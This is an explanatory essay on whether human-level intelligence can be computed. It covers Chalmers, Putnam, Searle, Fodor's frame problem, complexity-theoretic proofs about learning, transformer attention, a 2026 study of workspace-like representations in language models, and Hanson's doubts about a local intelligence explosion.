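In general, a computation has rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that state S and input I lead to state S′ and output O′. A physical system implements the computation if there is a mapping f from the system's states, inputs and outputs to those of the computation that meets this condition for every rule: whenever the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′. For Ann and Bob, f maps a raised flag to 1 and a lowered flag to 0, and the flags are also the output.

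Two lamps connected by switches could follow the same table. If each visitor turned a four-notch wheel by one notch, the wheel would also go through four states in the same order. But it would not implement the two-part computation, because no part of it corresponds to Ann. Chalmers requires each component of the computation to match a separate part of the physical system. He calls a computation described in terms of such components a combinatorial-state automaton.

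If a teacher holds Ann's flag down, Bob's flag will never change, however many people come through. Nobody can do anything similar to the wheel. A description in terms of parts is therefore more useful to an engineer, who can use it to predict what changing a part will do.

Chalmers argues that a brain is a very large system of this kind. If engineers built a machine whose parts affected one another in the same pattern, it would share every property that depends only on the pattern. He thinks these properties include learning and perception, because they are defined by what they do. Flying and digestion depend on more than the pattern, since an aeroplane can keep its internal pattern on the ground and a metal copy of a stomach would not break down food.

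This is his answer to critics who say that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. A hurricane needs wind and water, which a simulation lacks. Intellectual tasks are different, because if a simulated person adds 5 to 37 and gets 42, the answer is as good as anyone else's.

Miłkowski (2011) objects that this account leaves out properties such as timing, which matter in research on cognition. Timing also affects performance. If Ann and Bob took ten seconds to move their flags, they would miscount a crowd even with the right table.

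### The emulation argument

In another paper, *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers argues that people could create artificial intelligence by copying a brain. His argument has three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

He concludes that there will be such an intelligence unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

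He uses "machine" to mean a system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of other organs seem to. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The third premise then follows almost by definition, because for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone and sets consciousness aside.

The word "approximate" matters in the second premise because voltages in the brain vary continuously, so a tiny rounding error in a simulation might grow until the copy behaved differently from the original. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so thinking is unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. The copy would still behave as the original might have with slightly different noise.

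Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In April 2025, the MICrONS research consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times as large, and a map of connections does not show everything about how they work. In *Foundation Model of Neural Activity Predicts Response to New Stimulus Types*, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained an artificial neural network on recordings from mice. It learned to predict how neurons in the visual cortex would respond, even to types of image not in its training data. This is some evidence that programs can reproduce what parts of a brain do, though vision is only one of the brain's functions.

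Critics of the argument reject different premises.

- The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejects the first, because he thinks Gödel's theorem shows that people are more than machines. Some dualists also reject it, on the grounds that a nonphysical mind affects the brain.
- The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reject the second if it means emulation by a computer.
- John Searle and Ned Block reject the third if "intelligence" means more than behaviour. People who think that intelligence depends on a body or a context can also reject it, because a copied brain might not perform well on its own.

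Chalmers sees little evidence for the dualists' view but does not consider the matter settled. He points out that Dreyfus mainly argued against programs that follow explicit rules, but accepted that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a neural network, which engineers can also build.

He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. This is weaker than the emulation argument, because evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat.

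### Whether every object implements every computation

Putnam later turned against functionalism. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary object implements every computation that has a finite number of states and no input. By his argument, a rock would implement every such computation between 12:00 and 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it.
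2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages. Let "a" cover all the physical states that the rock goes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and let "b" cover all those in the second, fourth and sixth.
3. The rock then goes through the sequence a, b, a, b, a, b, a, exactly like a machine that alternates between two states.

The same method works for any other sequence. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. The philosopher Frances Egan notes that if they are right, explaining the mind as a computation is completely trivial.

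Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched the rock only to a record of one run. A computation's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's argument doesn't show that b would still have followed a if a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03. Similarly, in a film of Ann and Bob, the flags move correctly for the people who came through that day, but they would move the same way if the film were shown at an empty gate.

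Chalmers admits that Putnam's argument can be partly repaired. He proves that any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where somebody sets it implements every finite computation that takes no input, because each dial setting can stand for a different starting point. He concludes that such computations are too simple to describe a mind.

Adding input only partly solves the problem. A system with a dial and a record of all its inputs still implements every computation that has the same input and output as the system and whose states are not divided into parts. Suppose one program outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. A device that runs the first program would also implement the second if somebody added a dial and a record of inputs. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive, and it is one of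 his reasons for requiring that a computation's states be divided into separate parts.

This requirement is hard to meet by chance. Ann and Bob's table has eight entries, and each gives one of four possible next states. If a system's next states were chosen at random, the chance of matching the whole table would be 1 in 4⁸, or 1 in 65,536. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 parts that can each have ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, each with its own rule, so there is no reason to think Searle's wall would follow every rule.

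Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, disagrees with this account of implementation but still requires reliability. He holds that a system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably moves from state to state as the model's instructions specify.

Even if Putnam were right, a rock still could not answer questions, so his objection would not affect claims about performance. Putnam accepted that a system can implement a computation with inputs and outputs only if its own inputs and outputs match. His objection threatens only the idea that computation explains the performance. An engineer needs such an explanation because she wants to know what would happen if she changed a part, and she cannot learn that from Putnam's way of matching states.

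### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for handling the characters and passes back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker. The man is running a program but doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

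A common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, which does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand. Chalmers defends the reply with another thought experiment. Suppose each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced with a tiny demon that does the same job, and then neighbouring demons are repeatedly replaced with one that does the work of both, until a single demon is left. The pattern of causes and effects stays the same throughout, so Chalmers sees no point at which the speaker's mind would disappear. He argues that the last demon would not share the speaker's thoughts, even if it kept the whole pattern in its head, because two separate systems can exist in the same place.

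Whether a machine could perform intelligently doesn't depend on this dispute, because Searle assumes that the room gives excellent answers whether or not it understands them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similarly limited objection in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, but he treats intelligence as a separate question.

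A real man in a room would instead fail because he would be too slow, which is the reason Miłkowski raised. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion connection weights. If the man used each weight once, at one multiplication per second, he would need about 5,500 years to produce one word.

### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem does concern performance, because they claim that people can do something no program can.

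1. Take any consistent set of axioms and rules that is powerful enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that says, in effect, "these rules cannot prove G".
2. If the rules proved G, they could also prove that they had done so, which would contradict G. Since they are consistent, they cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
3. A program that proves theorems follows some set of rules like this, so it cannot prove its own G.
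4. People can see that G is true, so they can do something that the program cannot.

The weakness is in the fourth step. People can see only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and a program can prove that too. To know that G is true, they would have to know that the rules are consistent. Chalmers says there is no reason to believe that people can find this out for every set of rules. Even experts make mistakes about it. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of axioms for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell told him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

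The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out that people have the same kind of limit. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

Penrose also suggested that the brain relies on effects of quantum gravity that no program could compute. Chalmers replies that current physics provides no evidence of such effects. If Penrose were right, a mind would not be a computation in the usual sense. But Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers might still build a device that used the same effects.

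### Bodies and contexts

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied to Chalmers that intelligence comes from a rich exchange with the world through the senses and muscles, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people and machines.

This objection also applies to performance, because nobody could give a problem to an emulated brain that had no input. But Chalmers accepts that the environment contributes to the mind, and claims only that the right computation can contribute what a brain does. Engineers could connect the emulation to cameras and a robot, or give it a simulated body. An emulation of an adult's brain would also start with whatever the adult had learned by having a body. Heylighen's argument is a good reason to provide a body or a substitute, and it is stronger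 against a machine that has to learn everything from scratch. Language models have learned a great deal from text, though people with bodies wrote it.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, rather than to the agent alone. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They compare three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto eventually finds his way to a museum in Manhattan because the grid of streets limits how lost he can get. Notto gets there faster because he carries a notebook of directions. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there are no streets to help him, and cannot find his car. They conclude that the man and his surroundings together have the ability to navigate, just as a battery needs a wire and a socket to light a bulb.

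An obvious problem is that plants need carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle consider this problem profound and respond by excluding anything that all types of task require. Notto's notebook then counts as part of the intelligent system, but the oxygen he breathes does not. The agent is also present in every task, but they include it simply by presupposing it.

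Their examples show that performance depends on context, but they don't rule out studying the agent's contribution separately. Given the same streets, the same starting corner and no notebook, a healthy tourist will probably arrive before Otto.

Barack and Jaegle also conclude that AGI in the strict sense is impossible, because there is no such thing as performing tasks in general. They conclude too that g measures only how well people do on certain tests in classroom-like settings. Their argument resembles Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that there is no neutral way to weigh different tasks. It does not count against the view that a mind is a computation, because somebody could describe a man, his notebook and the streets as one large system with parts, as with Ann and Bob.

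The useful part of their thesis for an engineer is that she can improve the context as well as the agent. For example, the Provider Adapter harness raised GPT-6 Astra's scores across the ARC-AGI-3 games. Notto's notebook is a much narrower improvement because it helps only with the routes written in it. Oxygen, which Barack and Jaegle exclude, is closer to a hook, at least for a person who is short of it.

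### The lookup-table machine

None of these objections rules out a machine that performs as well as a person. But Block's lookup-table machine illustrates an important limit of the case for computation.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asked whether behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block distrusted the judges because people are easy to fool. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

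So Block imagined a machine that could pass without a gullible judge, because it replies sensibly to anything a person might type for an hour. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes how it could work. The machine has a table with an entry for every way the conversation could have gone so far, and each entry contains the next reply. The table must also store how long to wait before typing each reply, because a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Such a table could not exist in practice. Even if the judge had only 1,000 messages to choose from at each turn, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations of 20 turns, and the Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

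Block concluded that such a machine would have the intelligence of a toaster. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that it would not be intelligent, but thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. McDermott disagrees with both. He argues that somebody could produce the table automatically from a program that modelled a human mind, and that the machine might then be as intelligent as the program.

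These disagreements don't affect performance, because the table's replies are as good as the program's for the full hour. But an engineer would have to improve the table and the program in different ways, as a smaller example shows.

Suppose one machine adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by looking up the answer in a table with a million entries. A second machine is meant to add digit by digit and carry, but its programmer forgot the rule for carrying, and somebody made the table by copying this machine's answers. Both machines are then wrong for the same 833,625 pairs of numbers, the ones that involve carrying. The programmer can correct all of those answers by adding one rule, while somebody who had only the table would have to change each wrong entry separately.

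The programmer can also extend the method to four-digit numbers with little or no extra work, whereas the table would need 99 million more entries. If she still had the program that produced the table, she could correct that program and make a new table, but the improvement would be in the program.

So two systems can behave identically even though only one of them can be changed in a single place to improve many answers. The adding machine is easy to correct because many sums depend on the same rule. A program with a million separate rules, one for each sum, would be as hard to correct as the table, so being a program does not explain the difference.

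Engineers could likewise emulate a brain without knowing which features made its owner good at mathematics, just as someone can photocopy a proof without understanding it. They would have to copy the brain's parts and how those parts affect one another.

Chalmers recognises this limit. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He says that emulation is not obviously extendible, because once a copy is accurate enough, making it more accurate will not make it more intelligent. He makes the same point about biological reproduction, since getting better at sex does not lead people to have more intelligent children.

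Copying and speed would still be very useful. An emulation that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours, and its owners could run 100 copies on different problems. It would do better than the original person wherever extra time helps, such as in a timed exam or a long search for a proof. But Chalmers does not count speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Extra speed would not correct the original person's mistaken ideas.

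Emulations could also help researchers look for better ways of thinking. They could change one feature of an emulated brain, test it on many unrelated tasks, then restore the original and try another feature. The copies would be identical apart from the change, so these experiments would come much closer to an ideal intervention than experiments on living people can. Chalmers expects emulation to lead to more intelligent systems partly by helping people understand the brain in this way. But the experiments might also show that the brain is more like the table than the adding machine, with many separate features each affecting only a few tasks.

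## Whether general reasoning can be computed in practice

A mind could be a computation that takes too long to run. Jerry Fodor, one of the founders of the computational theory of mind, thought general reasoning raised this problem. He made the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and developed it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000).

### Fodor's argument

Fodor divided the mind into modules and a central system. A module, such as the part of vision that judges lengths, is fast because it uses very little information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The central system combines information from the senses, weighs evidence and makes plans. Fodor expected computation to explain the modules but not the central system.

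*Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) describes two features that Jerry Fodor thought made general reasoning difficult to compute. General reasoning is "isotropic", meaning that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. For example, a bride who hears about a strike at a foreign port may realise that her dress will be late. It is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that some properties of a belief depend on everything else the person believes.

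In the 2000 book, Fodor gave the example of someone who learns that there will be no wind tomorrow. This complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. On the classical computational theory, mental processes respond only to the form of a sentence-like thought, and that form is the same whichever plan the thought is part of.

1. How much a belief complicates a plan matters to thinking.
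2. If the classical theory is true, thinking responds only to features that a belief keeps in every context.
3. A feature that never changes can only add the same amount of complexity to every plan.
4. The belief about the wind adds a lot to one plan and nothing to another.
5. So the classical theory cannot explain thinking in general.

Ludwig and Schneider reject the third step, pointing to an example in Fodor's own book. The sentence "John loves Mary" adds three words to any text, which makes an odd word count even and an even word count odd. Adding one square to an L made of three squares can reduce the number of sides from six to four, while adding it to a bar of two squares can increase the number from four to six. A fixed feature can therefore have different effects in different surroundings. A program that had both the sailing plan and the forecast could find the conflict from the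 sentences alone.

This is a good answer to the claim that general reasoning cannot be computed in principle. But the program has to examine the plan as well as the forecast, and for other decisions it might have to examine all the information it has stored. Ludwig and Schneider call this the relevance problem and regard it as an unsolved empirical puzzle about how long the computation would take.

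### Pairs and subsets

Suppose someone has 100 beliefs, and any subset of them might matter. There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. The same computer could check all 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) in about five millionths of a second. Adding one more belief would double the number of subsets but add only 100 pairs.

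Fodor's pessimism is justified only if general reasoning is more like checking subsets than checking pairs. The fact that a judgement depends on every belief doesn't show that reasoning is like this. For example, the average of 100 exam marks depends on every mark, but calculating it takes only 99 additions and a division.

Other properties of a whole set are much harder to compute. One example is whether a set of beliefs could all be true together. There is a fast way to check this if each belief links at most two claims, as in "if the shop is open, Ann is at work", but the problem is NP-hard if beliefs can link three. A fast method for every case would then also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

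Many formal accounts of ideal reasoning also require computations that can take too long to be practical. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that updating a network of beliefs by the rules of probability is NP-hard, and Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that a standard form of planning is at least as hard. So Fodor's worry is well founded if general reasoning has to be ideal.

### The frame problem

By 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had run into a related difficulty while trying to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. It can prove that the object is in the garden, but it can't prove that the object is blue, because neither rule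 excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour.

A programmer can add a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, but almost every combination of an action and a property needs a rule like this. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules about what does not change. Researchers have largely solved this version of the problem by using logics with a general rule that things stay as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a pot of paint where the object lands.

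Philosophers use the same name for a broader problem, which Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, and it can leave its record of the room's temperature alone. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with a few dozen beliefs could check them all every time it moved its arm, but one that knew as much as a person could not. Many programs update only the facts that directly concern the task, and would miss the spoon.

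To check only the relevant beliefs, the robot needs a way to tell which ones are relevant, and relevance depends on the task. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but then the robot would have to recognise the context. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this would require a broader context, which the robot would also have to recognise, and so on without end.

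Fast searching does not solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that the two are worth looking up together.

### A proof about learning human behaviour

Unlike Fodor, who worried about running a general reasoner, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) worry about finding one. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they accept that treating human cognition as computation is useful, but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly obtain human-like cognition by learning from data.

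They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. She can collect examples, each of which pairs a situation s with something that a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves as a person might slightly more often than chance would predict:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, the program has to succeed only 5.1% of the time. Ingenia's method may also fail to find such a program on some attempts.

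The proof relies on another problem, which Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. The input is a set of random bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast method that always worked, she could solve this problem too.

1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and runs her method on them.
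2. She tests the resulting program on new strings.
3. If it does better than chance, the labels follow a short program. If repeated attempts all fail, they don't.

There is probably no fast way to solve Hirahara's problem, so there is probably none for Ingenia's either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable, and that any AI systems people build in the near future will be "decoys" at best.

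### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the examples in the informal statement of Ingenia's task come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. That includes sources that label examples with a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method that failed on those sources might still work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves.

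Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular set of beliefs hard to check for consistency because the general problem is hard. That set would be easy to check if each belief in it linked only two claims.

He also points out that the same proof would show that no program could feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, although a neural network did this in 2012. The proof would even show that no program could learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

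These objections are convincing. Like the no free lunch theorem, the proof covers many kinds of sources that nobody needs to learn from. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, describes the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But developers make such assumptions when they choose a design. The network that succeeded on ImageNet used the same pattern detectors in every part of an image, which works well for photographs because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right.

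Guerzhoy considers whether a different proof might work. People can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so perhaps some human behaviour is impossible to learn. However, people usually do long calculations on paper, and examples that included the written steps might be much easier to learn from. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that failure would not be interesting.

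He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody has described it precisely enough to prove this either way. The theorem does rule out a fast method guaranteed to learn from every source. Cognitive scientists have since cited the theorem as a reason not to replace human participants with AI systems in experiments, but experimenters would do better to compare the systems' answers with people's.

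### Heuristics

Fodor's critics also reply that people take shortcuts and make mistakes, so an intelligent machine could do the same. A chess novice knows all the rules needed to foresee a checkmate but often fails to do so. Dietrich and Fields (1995) argue that Fodor's thesis commits him to ideal rationality.

Fodor supported his view with an analogy to science, where a discovery in one field can count for or against a theory in another. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels doubt that this analogy helps us understand everyday thinking. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* defends the analogy against them but concludes that everyday thinking does not resemble science in exactly the way Fodor claimed.

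Fodor answered that a reasoner who considers only some beliefs still needs a way to choose them. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, ask the more modest question of how a mind's expectations of relevance can be better than arbitrary when it can't know in advance what will be relevant.

Experience is one possible source. Suppose a person's memory links each belief to 20 others that mattered at the same time in the past. Following these links for two steps reaches at most 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 beliefs, whether the person has a thousand beliefs or ten million. The bride would think of her dress if her memory linked ports to shipping and shipping to the dress. Otherwise she might miss the connection, as people often do.

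*Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examines the idea that people use shortcuts and only behave as if they were making ideal calculations. This idea cannot fully remove the difficulty of computing ideal answers, because a shortcut that always gave them would be a fast method for a problem that probably has none. Shortcuts must therefore give worse answers in some cases, unless people face only easy cases.

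An engineer can accept imperfect answers, because she only wants a machine that reasons as well as people do. But she still has to find shortcuts that work across many subjects. When Fodor wrote his second book, AI's successes were in narrow areas such as chess, where programmers knew in advance what could be relevant.

### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain has a "global workspace" of limited capacity. Many specialised processes work at the same time and compete to put information into the workspace, which then broadcasts its contents to all of them.

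In *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) used this theory to answer Fodor. Each specialised process checks whether the broadcast is relevant to its own task, so no central process has to search through everything the person knows. If 1,000 processes each make one check at the same time, the search takes no longer than a single check. In the bride's case, the workspace would broadcast the news of the strike, and the process that handles wedding plans would respond.

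This shows how a search could be fast, but it only partly explains how the brain finds what is relevant. Something still has to determine which information wins the competition, and each process can respond only to connections it can detect.

### Attention in transformers

Large language models use a mechanism called attention. Nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token in its context into three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. (The context is the text that the model is currently working on.) For the token at position i, the mechanism calculates

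outputᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

Both sums run over position i and all earlier positions. The product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j, where the query and key are each lists of d numbers. Dividing by the second sum makes the weights add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division by √d, the first gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two share the rest equally.

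Training adjusts how the model produces its queries and keys until the attention weights are useful for predicting text, so no programmer has to list which words are relevant to which. Any token can affect any later one, so reasoning within the context is isotropic in Fodor's sense.

The amount of computation attention needs grows with the number of pairs of tokens, not the number of subsets. A context of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs. Each layer repeats the comparison many times, but this only multiplies the computation by a fixed amount. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, so they can combine information from several tokens without examining every subset. They may still miss a combination that matters, so attention is also a heuristic, but one learned in training.

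Attention also weakens Fodor's argument about context. The token "wind" starts with the same numbers in every text, but after a few layers the numbers depend on whether the text is about sailing or driving. This happens on ordinary digital computers, so step-by-step computation can be sensitive to context, though Fodor could say that such a system is not classical because its representations change with context.

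### Workspace-like representations in language models

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that these models have something like a global workspace, although nobody designed them to have one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it was not about to do so.

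For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to this list, h, at one layer would affect the lists at the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. They averaged the results over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(t), where t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the changed token, and t′ is that position or any later one. Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's final step, which converts the result into word scores, gives a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model produce. The averaging separates the model's general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's effect in one text. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They treat combinations of a few of these word-related components, usually no more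 than 25, as the model's workspace.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

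They also tested whether different tasks could use the same component. Swapping France for China made the model answer questions about the country's capital, language and continent correctly for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is good evidence of broadcasting for some concepts, but not all.

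The workspace mattered for some tasks and not for others. When a passage was in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace changed the model's choice of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. Removing the ten most active workspace components at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

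This resembles Fodor's division between general reasoning and modules, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

The workspace also has a limited capacity. About 25 components were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the workspace at any point. So a model can reason about a wide range of subjects while keeping only a few things in its workspace.

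The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, and produces some results that the researchers can't make sense of. The model also broadcasts information in a single pass through its layers, while the brain uses feedback loops. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it invited outside experts to comment. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

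Gurnee and colleagues did not find out what makes a concept enter the workspace, which is the most important gap for Fodor's argument. They did find that the task affects which concepts enter. Numbers appeared in a model's workspace when the researchers asked how long a line of text was, but not when the model only had to break lines at the right width. Something in the model selects what the task needs, but nobody has yet explained how.

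### Knowledge outside the context

Fodor's argument no longer gives much reason to expect that machines will be unable to reason about many subjects with a feasible amount of computation. Current models can answer a question that combines tax law, cookery and chemistry without a programmer having listed what is relevant to what. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at the ARC-AGI-3 games without being told the rules. These results don't show that people reason in the same way, or that a model reaches the best judgement given everything it knows, though people don't always do that either.

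Fodor's point still partly applies to information outside the context, because attention compares only the tokens within it. Much of a model's information is stored in its connection weights. The model can use this information with a predictable amount of computation per token, but it doesn't compare every stored fact with every other. It may therefore fail to use a fact if the context contains no cue for it.

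Updating this knowledge is also difficult. A model told that a factory has burned down can work out some of the consequences during that conversation, but its weights don't change and still reflect a world where the factory is open. Developers could train the model on a report of the fire, but it might not revise everything it had learned that depended on the factory, which is the same problem the robot had with the spoon.

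A model can also use documents stored elsewhere, such as a company's files. A common method is to search for the passages that most resemble the question and put them into the context. Comparing a question with a billion passages is feasible, but a relevant passage may not resemble the question. If a bride asks when her dress will arrive, the search may miss a report about a port strike that never mentions dresses.

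The model could find the report by searching first for how the dress is travelling, then for which port it will pass through, and then for any news from that port. Each search takes little computation, but deciding which searches to make and when to stop is hard.

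## The argument that there is no single place to improve intelligence

A machine could reason about many subjects in a feasible amount of time and still have no single part that engineers could improve to make it more intelligent in general, because its abilities might come from thousands of separate parts. The economist Robin Hanson thinks brains and software are both like this. He wrote in 2014 that a mind is intelligent because it has many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

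Hanson objects to a scenario he calls a local intelligence explosion, in which one small project builds a machine that improves itself and within weeks or months becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he expects the improvements to come gradually and from the whole economy.

### Hanson's premises

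Hanson made his case in blog posts and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). It has four premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
2. Brains and programs do most tasks by combining many modules, each of which has a limited job.
3. Most of a mind's value comes from the detail that its modules have accumulated. The architecture that organises the modules matters much less, and so does any general theory of intelligence.
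4. Improving a module is expensive and helps only the tasks that use it.

If these claims are true, no single change can make a mind much more intelligent. Building a much more intelligent machine would require better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thinks this is far more innovation than one project could produce, even one as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons.

In 2011 Hanson compared a general theory of intelligence to a general theory of "betterness", which would tell people how to improve anything. Nobody expects a powerful theory of betterness, because "better" covers too many unrelated things. One reader correctly objected that a better cup of tea and a better planet obviously have no mechanism in common, whereas mental tasks might. The comparison shows that things described by the same word need not have the same cause, but Hanson still needs evidence that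 success at different mental tasks has separate causes.

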